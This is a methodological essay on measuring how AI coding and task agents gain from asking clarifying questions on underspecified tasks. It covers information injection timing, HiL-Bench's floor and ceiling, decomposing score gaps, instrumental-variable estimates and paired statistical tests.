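A quota removes the decision about whether to ask. *Ask or Assume?* instead gives that decision to a second agent, which reads the history of the coding agent's actions and looks for missing information. The study compared this system with four other conditions on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. The scores are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

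| Condition | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no user | 54.8% |
| One agent, prompted at each turn to check for gaps | 61.2% |
| Separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Prompt makes a question compulsory before any work | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

The separate agent did no better than a prompt that made asking compulsory, but it has the advantage of not questioning the user on every task. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article that summarises the study for programmers, the system asked questions on 68.8% of the issues. It solved 76.9% of the issues where it asked nothing, and the agent with no user solved 77.6% of those.

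These figures imply that the whole gain came from the issues where the system asked questions. The percentages match whole numbers of issues if the test had 500 and the system asked questions on 344 of them. On those 344, the agent with no user solved 153 and the system solved 227, a rise from 44% to 66%. On the other 156, the system solved one fewer than the agent with no user. Most of those 156 were issues that the coding agent could already solve.

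This arrangement gives every model a dedicated check for missing information, but it doesn't equalise how often the models ask. With the same system, Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions, against 3.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the issues where it asked. Both solved 69.4% overall, so their scores alone don't show that Kimi K2.6 needed far more of the user's time.

A separate agent can also fail to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) compared several methods of deciding what to ask in coding tasks, each limited to five questions. It found that the approach from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions because a language model still decides whether to ask. *CONTRA*'s own method, which searches widely for possible questions and then filters them, had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5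 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To hold the decision of when to ask constant, an evaluator could use one fixed model to look for gaps and change only the model that writes the code. The coding model's actions would still influence what the fixed model sees. The result would measure how well each coding model works with a model that asks good questions, but not how well it asks questions itself.

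## Supplying the missing information without a question

An evaluator can give every model the same facts without relying on questions. With injection, the harness gives the agent the missing information at a chosen moment, whether or not the agent would have asked. In the vague bug report example, the user would write again a little later with the error message. Even a model that never asks, such as Gemini 3 Flash, then receives it. But the test no longer measures whether a model notices that information is missing or can ask a good question about it.

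Gulati and colleagues used injection to test how much it matters when the missing information arrives. They ran four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark only, DeepSeek V3.2) on 84 incomplete tasks, in over 6,000 runs.

### Where the incomplete tasks come from

The 84 tasks are a subset of *LHAW*, in which Pu and colleagues turned complete tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-bench Pro into 285 incomplete ones. A language model first marks the pieces of each instruction that could be removed and sorts them into four kinds:

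- goal: what to produce, such as a file in a certain format
- constraint: a rule to follow, such as a date range or a threshold
- input: where to find the data, such as a folder
- context: background knowledge, such as what a company means by a "qualified lead"

The model also rates each piece from 0 to 1 on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A piece's priority is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

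The name of an output file is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. An agent could find the name of an input file by listing a folder, so its priority is about 0.5.

Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces from each instruction. They used trial runs to sort the incomplete versions and also to find deletions that had created a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a sensible request for all users.

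The trials are needed because deleting text doesn't always remove information. One payroll task loses the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings but keeps the attendance data, the salary rates and a column headed "Total Earnings", so an agent can easily work out the goal. The 84 tasks in the injection study include 19 that agents had reliably solved without the missing text, so an injected message could add little there.

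An agent's success rate also depends on how the evaluator removes information. In a test on 233 versions of office tasks, an agent solved 30% when the text was deleted and 19% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may alert them that something is missing. Their benchmark uses deletions.

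### Choosing the moment

Gulati and colleagues first measured how long each model usually takes on each task. This usual length, B, is the average number of actions over three runs with the complete task, rounded to a whole number. A message due at a fraction t of the run arrives at action

max(1, ⌊B × t⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the three runs took 11, 12 and 14 actions, B is 12. A message due at 50% arrives at action 6, and one due at 10% arrives at action 1, because 1.2 rounds down to 1.

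At the next break between turns, the harness inserts a message written to sound like an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The tool for asking questions is switched off. Each model attempts each task three times in each of seven conditions: with the complete task, with the missing information never supplied, and with the message inserted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run of usual length.

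The messages come from templates, and some are hard to understand. One says that the user is looking at "last month of 2022" and then adds "Also, 0.50", without explaining what the number refers to. An agent can receive a fact in this form and still be unable to use it.

Rounding also makes the timing less precise on short tasks. Runs on the tool-use tasks in MCP-Atlas usually take 6 to 20 actions, so a message due at 10% arrives at the first action in all but the longest runs. In a six-action run, the messages due at 10% and 30% both arrive at action 1. On SWE-bench Pro, some runs averaged a single action, which makes all five injection conditions the same.

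Even where rounding is no problem, the models receive the message after different amounts of work. At 50%, a model that usually needs 8 actions gets it at action 4, and one that usually needs 20 gets it at action 10. The method equalises the share of the run that has passed, but the slower model may have explored much more by then.

### An early goal and a late one

The table shows the share of task-and-model pairs in which the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

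| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

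On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a run helps almost as much as supplying it at the start, but by 70% it no longer helps. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models defaulted to JSON, a format for programs. When told at 10% that the user wanted CSV, the models produced it from the outset. When told at 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

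The figures for goals on MCP-Atlas come from only 18 pairs and correspond to 14 successes at 10%, 9 at 30% and 7 at 70%. Even if no pair improved with the later message, a fall from 14 to 9 would not quite be significant (p = 0.06), but a fall from 14 to 7 would be (p = 0.02). So the loss of value by 70% is better established than the steep drop by 30%.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input stays useful until about halfway through a run, since an agent can find some of these inputs by exploring. The MCP-Atlas results support this only weakly. Supplying the information 30% or 50% of the way through raised the score by only 0.03 over never supplying it, or about one extra success in 28 pairs. The gradual decline is clearer on SWE-bench Pro, where supplying an input even at 90% raised the score by 12 points.

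Goals behaved differently on SWE-bench Pro, too. Supplying a missing goal 70% of the way through the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.81. This contradicts the general claim in the study's abstract that supplying information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than supplying none. Across all benchmarks and kinds of information, the study has 22 comparisons between a message at 70% or 90% and no message. Agents did worse with the late message in 6, the same in 4 and better in 12.

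MCP-Atlas provides no evidence about how the timing of a constraint affects performance, because the models solved only 12% of those tasks with or without the constraint. This low score is puzzling because Pu and colleagues had kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three models could solve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash solved 87% and 93% of them. The drop from around 90% to 12% on complete tasks suggests a difference in the harness or the grading. It also makes the study's other absolute scores less trustworthy, though comparisons between timings may hold.

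An evaluator who injects the missing information at one fixed point for all models would want the best timing to be the same for each. Gulati and colleagues argue that timing effects depend mostly on the task, because models agreed closely on TheAgentCompany's office tasks (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But these correlations measure agreement on which tasks the models solved, and models will agree on that if some tasks are harder than others. Timing also made little difference on the office tasks.

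### Why late information can fail to help

Late information helped much more in *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Agents started 165 web tasks with an incomplete request, and the user added the missing requirement 60% of the way through. The harness replayed the agent's recorded actions up to that point, so the runs with and without the addition began identically. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 22 tasks without the addition. With it, Opus 4.5 solved 91 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 73.

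One reason for the larger gains may be that Zou and colleagues checked that every added message was necessary. Another may be that their agents had more time to use the message. Most of their agents' gains came within about ten actions of the message, but an agent given the goal at 70% of a ten-action run on MCP-Atlas has only three of the usual actions left. Gulati and colleagues call the usual run length an "action budget" and don't state whether agents could exceed it. If agents couldn't, the limit would partly explain why supplying the goal late didn't help.

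Agents may also stick to early guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn without the model having to ask. Across 15 models, now mostly superseded, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction to 65% when it was revealed gradually. The models often filled gaps with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much.

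That study includes a control that the injection experiment lacks. Splitting an instruction changes its wording as well as its timing, so Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the reworded pieces at once. If a model does well with this list but badly with the gradual version, the timing is the cause. In the injection experiment, the complete task uses the original wording, while the injected fact comes from a template. Sending the templated fact right after the incomplete task, before the agent's first action, would separate the effects of wording and timing. This control might also explain why inputs supplied at 10% on SWE-bench Pro gave a higher score than the complete task, though with 24 pairs the difference could be chance.

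### A mandatory first step also sets the timing

A prompt that requires a question at the start gets the model an answer early, when supplying a missing goal helps most. When asking was optional, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its office-work sessions on average. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the goal 10% of the way through added 38 points, while supplying it at 30% or 50% added 4 to 10. An evaluator who compares mandatory with optional asking could therefore attribute to the question itself a gain that comes largely from its timing.

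The same applies to Qwen 3 Coder in Ambig-SWE, where it had to ask before opening any files while Claude Sonnet 4 could explore first. The advantage of getting the information earlier may have been small, since supplying a goal at 10% instead of 30% added only 5 points in the injection results for code repair.

Asking before exploring can also leave more gaps unresolved. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 63% of the gaps in database tasks when it had normal access to the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the task description and a tool for asking. On tasks like these, a single round of questions before any work would leave most of the missing information undiscovered.

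### HiL-Bench's floor and ceiling

Another way to deal with differences in asking is to let each model decide whether to ask, and to measure its floor and ceiling as well. HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, measures the floor by giving the model no way to ask and the ceiling by supplying all the missing information at the start. The model also attempts the tasks with an optional tool called ask_human.

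The benchmark has 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model answers by writing a query. Human annotators put three to five gaps, or "blockers", into each task. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

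The annotators designed the blockers so that an agent can't guess the answers or find them by searching. The tasks were selected so that reference models solved no more than 5% of them without asking, and at least one model solved close to 90% with full information.

All figures in the table are percentages. Success means solving a task at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, optional asking | Database blockers resolved | Coding, full information | Coding, optional asking | Coding blockers resolved |
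|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 15 | 72 | 3 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 | 17 | 23 | 64 | 2 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 60 | 88 | 7 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62 | 69 | 12 | 36 |

On database tasks, the four models score within 5 points of each other with full information, but the gap between the best and worst grows to 33 points when asking is optional, so their ability to write queries can't explain most of that gap. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by 19 points with full information but trails it by 5 when asking is optional.

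The gaps look enormous partly because a task requires every blocker to be resolved. Suppose an agent resolves each blocker with probability r, independently of the others, and solves any task with k blockers once it has resolved them all. Its chance of success in at least one of three attempts is

1 − (1 − rᵏ)³.

Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the database blockers, and these tasks have about four each. If it resolved each blocker independently, it would resolve all four in about 15% of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts on 38% of tasks, which matches its reported score. The same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro its reported 34%. For the two GPT models it gives less than 1%, so their useful questions were probably concentrated on a few tasks. With one blocker per task, Opus's 62% would give a success rate of about 95% over three attempts, if full information were always enough.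 The difference between the ceiling and the optional score therefore depends heavily on how many blockers each task has.

### The penalty for needless questions

Asking about everything could close the gap without any judgement about what is missing, so HiL-Bench also scores the questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. The benchmark combines them into

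Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

This penalty doesn't affect the success rate, so an evaluator has to read the two scores together. On the SQL database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and Opus 4.6 asked 4.5, although they resolved similar shares of the blockers.

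The simulated human is also strict about how an agent asks. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either a prepared answer or the words "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers several blockers, it gives the answer for only one. In Ambig-SWE, most models put several questions into one message, so they would miss some answers with this simulator. The replies are consistent, though, and the simulator can't add extra facts.

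Newer models do far better. In December 2026, the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, and GPT-5.4 at 10% with optional asking, averaged over both kinds of task. Some older models score higher there than in the paper (Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%), so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The leaderboard doesn't list full-information scores next to these results, so a reader can't tell whether the top model missed the remaining 20 points because it didn't ask questions or because it couldn't have solved the tasks anyway.

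### What injection and bracketing leave unmeasured

Injection fixes which facts the agent gets and when, so it can show how well a model changes course when new information arrives, but not whether the model would have obtained that information from a user. Gulati and colleagues note that agents may plan differently when they know they can't ask, and say their results should therefore be treated as upper limits on the value of the information. The true value could be higher, though, because an agent that asks when it gets stuck knows why it needs the answer and may use it better than an unexpected message.

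Bracketing, as in HiL-Bench, fixes the tasks, the tools and the available answers, but leaves the asking to the model. The score with optional asking is closer to what a user would get, but a low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Recall and precision help show whether the agent noticed the gaps and asked about them well. Bracketing still can't separate the effect of when the agent asks from the effect of how it uses the answers, because the full-information condition supplies everything at the start and never requires the agent to revise its work.

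The optional score also depends on the prompt and harness. Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models asked early in SWE-agent, the harness HiL-Bench uses, while GPT-5.5 explored more before asking in OpenAI's Codex. Changing the harness can therefore change both when a model gets answers and how many it gets, even if the floor and ceiling stay the same.

For a model that hardly ever asks questions, such as Qwen 3 Coder, bracketing would show little more than how much it could have done with all the information in advance. Giving Qwen and Sonnet 4 the same facts at the same point during the work would test how well each uses them, without adding a question phase for only one model. However, this would not credit the model that asks better questions.

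## Separating the effect of asking from success at the task

Let a be a model's ask rate, p₁ its success rate on the tasks where it asked a question, and p₀ its success rate on the tasks where it didn't. Its score S is the average of the two success rates, weighted by how often each applies:

S = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀.

For model A in the earlier invented example, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Two models can differ in a, p₁ or p₀, and an evaluator can calculate how much of the gap between their scores corresponds to each.

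### Splitting the gap between two models

Demographers have the same problem with death rates. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a difference into a part due to the mix of ages and a part due to the death rates at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) restates her formula. In an evaluation, the mix of tasks with and without a question replaces the mix of ages, and p₁ and p₀ replace the death rates at each age.

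The derivation needs one identity, which holds for any four numbers:

xy − x′y′ = (x − x′) × (y + y′)/2 + (y − y′) × (x + x′)/2.

Let a′, p₁′, p₀′ and S′ be the second model's values. Applying the identity to a × p₁ and to (1 − a) × p₀, then collecting the terms that contain a − a′, gives

S − S′ = (a − a′) × (m₁ − m₀) + m × (p₁ − p₁′) + (1 − m) × (p₀ − p₀′).

Here m is the average of the two ask rates, m₁ the average of p₁ and p₁′, and m₀ the average of p₀ and p₀′. The first term is the ask-rate part of the gap, and the other two add up to the success part.

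Yan and colleagues report all the necessary numbers for their test in which asking is optional. A model succeeds in this test if it mentions the hidden flaw in a question or an answer.

| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | 0.5237 | 0.1376 |
| Success when asking | 0.9736 | 0.9888 |
| Success when not asking | 0.1521 | 0.2228 |

The formula for S gives GPT-4o 58.2% and o3 32.8%, a lead of 25.4 points for GPT-4o. (These scores differ from the published ones by less than 0.1 point, because about two of each model's 654 replies were neither a question nor an answer.) The two parts are:

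- ask rate: 0.3861 × (0.9812 − 0.1875) = 0.306, or +30.6 points
- success: 0.3307 × (−0.0152) + 0.6693 × (−0.0707) = −0.052, or −5.2 points

GPT-4o's lead is therefore entirely associated with its higher ask rate. It did slightly worse than o3 both when it asked and when it didn't. Each part of the gap has a standard error of about 2 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, so the −5.2 probably reflects a real difference, but the estimate is imprecise.

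The same calculation for two other pairs gives quite different pictures. The figures are in points, and rounding affects the last row.

| Comparison | Lead | Ask-rate part | Success part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over o3 | 25.4 | +30.6 | −5.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B over GPT-4o | 22.0 | +32.6 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o over Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.7 | −4.6 | +9.4 |

GPT-4o's small lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have been about twice as large if both models had asked equally often and each had kept its own success rates.

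Using averages as weights is a convention. Weighting the ask-rate part by o3's success rates instead makes it 29.6 points and the success part −4.2. With GPT-4o's success rates, the parts are 31.7 and −6.3. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, with a separate term for what arises from both differences together. With o3 as the baseline, its parts are 29.6, −6.3 and 2.1. The choice matters little here, but it can matter more when asking helps one model much more than the other.

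Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only published rates, not results for individual tasks. If an evaluator reports a, p₁ and p₀ for every model, any reader can calculate the split.

### Each model chose where to ask

The split is only descriptive. Each model chose which tasks to ask about, so the split doesn't show that o3 would gain 30 points by asking as often as GPT-4o.

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates the selection problem with an example of people choosing between hunting and fishing. If everyone picks the occupation they are better at, comparing the average catches of hunters and fishers doesn't show what a hunter would catch by fishing. Similarly, a model may ask mainly when it is stuck, or mainly when it has identified exactly what is wrong, so comparing success rates between runs with and without questions doesn't show the effect of asking.

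Let q be the success rate that a model would have had without asking, on the tasks where it did ask. Then

p₁ − p₀ = (p₁ − q) + (q − p₀).

The first bracket is the effect of asking on those tasks. The second is the difference in difficulty between tasks where the model asked and tasks where it didn't. An ordinary test with optional asking measures p₁ and p₀ but not q.

The two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* shows how misleading p₁ − p₀ can be. It solved 66.0% of the issues where it asked and 76.9% of those where it didn't, so asking appears to lower success by 10.9 points. But the agent with no user solved only 44.5% of the issues where the two-agent system asked. If that figure is a fair estimate of q, asking raised success on those issues by 21.5 points, from a baseline 32.4 points below the success rate on the other issues. Under Kitagawa's formula, a higher ask rate would count against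 such a system, even though its questions helped.

The same caution applies to the conclusion in Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al.) that asking for file locations improves performance for most models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for instance, solved 60% of the issues where it obtained the locations and 38% of the others. But it obtained them on only 9% of issues, and those may have been easier for other reasons.

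Yan and colleagues' test with a required question is a rough check on whether p₁ applies to every item. If it did, a model that always asks would score p₁. With a required question, o3 and GPT-4o scored within 5 points of p₁, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL scored more than 20 points below it, and LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3.5-Vision scored about 10 points above it. So o3 probably would have gained about as much as the split suggests, but nobody could have known that from only the results where asking was optional.

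### Prompts as randomised encouragement

An evaluator can't make a model ask without changing something else, but can assign the prompt. Medical researchers do much the same when they can't assign a treatment. In a trial that Imbens describes, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. They could then compare all patients whose doctors got the letter with all patients whose doctors didn't, regardless of whether the patients were vaccinated.

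The letter raised the vaccination rate from 19% to 31%, and flu-related hospital visits fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. If the letter could affect health only through vaccination, the whole 1.5-point fall came from the 12% or so of patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. Dividing one by the other gives a fall of 12.5 points among those patients. (The standard error is 9 points, so the trial doesn't establish that the vaccine helped them.)

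For an evaluation, let E be a prompt that encourages or requires questions and N a neutral one. The effect of the prompt is

S(E) − S(N),

the difference between the model's scores over all tasks, including those where it ignored the encouragement. The effect of asking, on tasks where the prompt changed whether the model asked, is

[S(E) − S(N)] / [a(E) − a(N)],

where a(E) and a(N) are the ask rates under the two prompts. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this second quantity the local average treatment effect, and Angrist, Imbens and Rubin developed the reasoning further in 1996.

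In PersonaCUABench, requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question raised its ask rate by 62 percentage points and changed its average task completion by −0.013. That change is the effect of the prompt. Dividing it by 0.62 gives −0.021 as the effect of asking, which is still within the noise because the division increases the error by the same factor.

The division is valid only under four assumptions:

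- **Random assignment.** The tasks under the two prompts must be comparable. This is easy in an evaluation, because the evaluator can run every task under both.
- **The prompt affects asking.** For Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked in Ambig-SWE's detection test, the formula would divide by zero.
- **The prompt never discourages a question.** Deepseek-v2 asked less as encouragement increased, so this can fail badly.
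- **The prompt affects success only through asking.** Imbens calls this the most critical of the assumptions and typically the most controversial.

The formula can give the wrong sign if a prompt also discourages a model from asking on some tasks. Suppose a prompt makes a model ask on an extra 30% of tasks, where asking raises success by 10 points, but stops it from asking on another 10%, where asking would have raised success by 50 points. The prompt changes overall success by 3 − 5 = −2 points and raises the ask rate by 20 points. Dividing the first change by the second gives an estimated effect of −10 points, although asking helps on both groups of tasks.

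Even when all four assumptions hold, the result applies only to tasks where the prompt changed whether the model asked. The economist Angus Deaton finds such an effect hard to make sense of, since nobody chose that group because it was interesting. Imbens replies that it is often the only group for which researchers can get a definite answer from the data. For the flu sample as a whole, the same assumptions show only that the average effect of vaccination lies between −24 and +64 points.

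Deaton's objection has some merit when an evaluator compares models. A prompt that changes o3's behaviour on 86% of items changes InternVL's on at most 9%, so the estimated effects of asking for the two models describe different sets of items. The effect of the prompt itself covers all the tasks and needs only the first assumption, so an evaluator should report it whether or not the division is justified.

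### When a prompt does more than produce a question

A mandatory step violates the fourth assumption if its wording reveals that details are missing, as the warning in Ambig-SWE's Interaction prompt does. Ambig-SWE has no condition that gives the model this warning without a user to ask, so the size of the warning's own effect is unknown.

Suppose the warning alone raises success by w. The formula then gives

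effect of asking + w / [a(E) − a(N)].

If w is 4 points, the estimate is 10 points too high when the prompt raises the ask rate by 40 points, and 40 points too high when the prompt raises it by only 10.

A mandatory step can also change the success of a model that counts as asking under both prompts, by making it ask earlier or ask four questions instead of one. The flu letter may have had the same weakness, since Imbens suggests that it could have led doctors to give other advice to patients who would have had the vaccine anyway.

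The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the encouraging prompt never discourages questions and affects success only through asking, the share of tasks where the model asks and succeeds can't fall. InternVL asked and succeeded on 80.1% of items when asking was optional, but succeeded on only 66.9% when it had to ask. That drop is more than five standard errors, so at least one assumption is false for InternVL. In the flu trial, the share of patients who were vaccinated and hospitalised also fell, from 2.16% without the letter to 2.11% with it, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumptions, because a warning that helps on every task would also pass.

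### Six conditions for every model

A better remedy is to run each model on the same tasks under enough conditions to measure these effects directly. Five of the six conditions use the incomplete tasks:

1. No channel: the model can't question anyone, and the prompt doesn't mention missing details.
2. Warning, no channel: the prompt also states that details are missing, but nobody can supply them.
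3. Optional asking.
4. A mandatory step, with the same warning as in condition 2.
5. Injection: the harness supplies the missing facts before the model's first action.

The sixth gives the model the complete task. The table shows invented scores, in percent, for two models.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 30 | 34 |
| Warning, no channel | 32 | 42 |
| Optional asking | 54 | 34 |
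| Mandatory step | 58 | 60 |
| Injection | 62 | 66 |
| Complete task | 65 | 70 |

Subtracting one condition from another gives the following, in points:

| Contrast | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning minus no channel | Effect of learning that details are missing | 2 | 8 |
| Optional minus no channel | What the model gains from permission to ask | 24 | 0 |
| Mandatory minus warning | Gain from required questions and their answers | 26 | 18 |
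| Injection minus no channel | Gain from the facts without a question | 32 | 32 |
| Injection minus mandatory | Shortfall when the model has to ask for the facts | 4 | 6 |
| Complete minus injection | Cost of getting the facts separately from the task | 3 | 4 |

Comparing only the no-channel and mandatory conditions, as Ambig-SWE does, would show almost equal gains from interaction, 28 points for A and 26 for B, but the warning accounts for 8 of B's points and only 2 of A's. Both models gain 32 points from the facts themselves, so B's weakness is in obtaining them by asking, and above all in not asking when it has the choice.

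For these readings to hold, the injected message has to contain the same facts that the simulated user could reveal. In Ambig-SWE the user knows which files to change, so both the injected message and the complete version of the task should include the file locations. The timing should match as well, since a goal supplied late can help much less than one supplied early.

The difference in task success between mandatory and optional asking combines the effect of requiring the model to ask with the effect of warning it that information is missing. An evaluator could isolate the effect of the requirement by adding the same warning to the optional prompt, but that prompt would then no longer test whether the model notices the missing information by itself.

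The mandatory step also uses up turns and makes the model put its uncertainty into words, which might help or hurt performance regardless of the answers. To remove this ambiguity, an evaluation could add a condition in which the simulated user replies to every question that it doesn't have that information. The model would still have to ask, but it would get no information from the replies. The difference in success rate between an informative user and this one would measure the value of the answers, at least if the empty replies don't themselves disrupt the model's work.

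An evaluator can apply the same idea to a single answer. Li and colleagues, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, compare a conversation that contains the user's reply with the same conversation after deleting it. They measure how much the reply changes a fixed reference model's support for the correct final answer:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it),

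where P is the probability that the reference model assigns. They use this quantity as a reward in training. For an agent, an evaluator could restart the run from the point just after the question, several times with the reply and several times without. That would estimate p₁ − q on exactly those tasks where the model chose to ask. It would be expensive, and the reference model's probabilities are a cheaper but less direct substitute.

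Evaluators should also run the complete tasks twice, once with optional asking and once with the mandatory step, to measure how often a model asks needlessly and whether needless questions hurt its work.

### Checking that the conditions took effect

The labels on the conditions describe what the evaluator intended. The logs should confirm four things:

- how often each model asked in each condition, including the mandatory one
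- how many questions it asked, and when
- how often the replies contained the missing fact
- whether injected messages arrived before the model had finished

If a model skips the mandatory step on 30% of tasks, the evaluator should still include those tasks in the model's main score. Dropping them would leave only the tasks where the model complied, which brings back the selection problem the design was meant to avoid. A second analysis can divide the difference in score between conditions by the change in ask rate, if its assumptions seem reasonable. Enforcing a minimum can also raise compliance.

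### Paired tests and uncertainty

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For results that are either solved or not solved, the standard error of a score s on n tasks is

√(s × (1 − s) / n).

With 500 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. With 100 tasks, it is 5 points.

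For the difference between two scores on the same tasks, the standard error is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the results across tasks. If r were 0, the difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Usually r is positive, because the same tasks tend to be hard in both conditions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a large number of model pairs and found that on most benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified included, the difference has about the same standard error as a single score. That corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

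A paired test gets this advantage by using the result on each task. Suppose a model solves 80 of 500 tasks only with the mandatory step and 45 only with the warning. The gain is 35 tasks, or 7 points, with a standard error of

√(80 + 45 − 35²/500) / 500 = 0.022.

The standard error is again 2.2 points, so the gain is about three times as large. The test should be two-sided. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested only whether more information improved results, and such a test can't detect harm like InternVL's 13-point drop.

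Publishing the result for each task would let readers repeat these tests. This matters for Ambig-SWE because its versions report different scores and p-values for the two newer models. The estimate that Qwen 3 Coder gained at least 14 points from interaction depends on a p-value of 6.87 × 10⁻¹⁷. With the p-value of 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ in another version of the paper, the minimum gain is only 25 issues, or 5 points.

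That version gives a p-value of 9.12 × 10⁻⁶ for Claude Sonnet 4's improvement from Interaction to Full. This is consistent with the 62% implied by the file-location table and the reported 89% share, so it removes the main reason for preferring the 41.8% in the text. But its p-value for Sonnet 4's gain over Hidden, 6.34 × 10⁻¹⁸, would require a gain of more than 70 issues, which is implausible if only 100 issues had a Hidden result. Neither version reliably shows how much these two models gained.

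### Comparing the gains of two models

The question of which model gains more from asking involves four scores. In the invented table it is

(58 − 32) − (60 − 42) = 8 points in favour of A.

The evaluator should calculate this difference of differences for each task, then its average and standard error across tasks. If each model's gain has a standard error of 2.2 points and the two gains are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.2, or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval for A's advantage would then run from about 2 to 14 points. If none of the four sets of results were correlated, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would include zero.

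Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of tasks. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

tasks, where V is the variance of the per-task quantity. For the difference of differences above, V is about 0.5. Detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 1,600 tasks, three times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

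Repeating each run can make up for some of the shortage. V comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from a model solving a task on one attempt and failing it on the next. Averaging K runs divides the second part by K. Wang found that the second part is usually larger in paired comparisons, and expects repetition to help even more when the two systems are similar. One model under two prompts is an example. In Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five checkpoints increased the difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

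If 70% of V came from variation between attempts, five runs per task would reduce V from 0.5 to 0.22. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference of differences would fall from 3.2 to 2.1 points. New tasks would give more precision for the same number of runs, but an existing benchmark may have no more tasks to add. Six conditions with five runs on each of 500 tasks would require 15,000 runs per model. An evaluator who can't do that many could drop conditions, but should keep the same tasks in those that remain.

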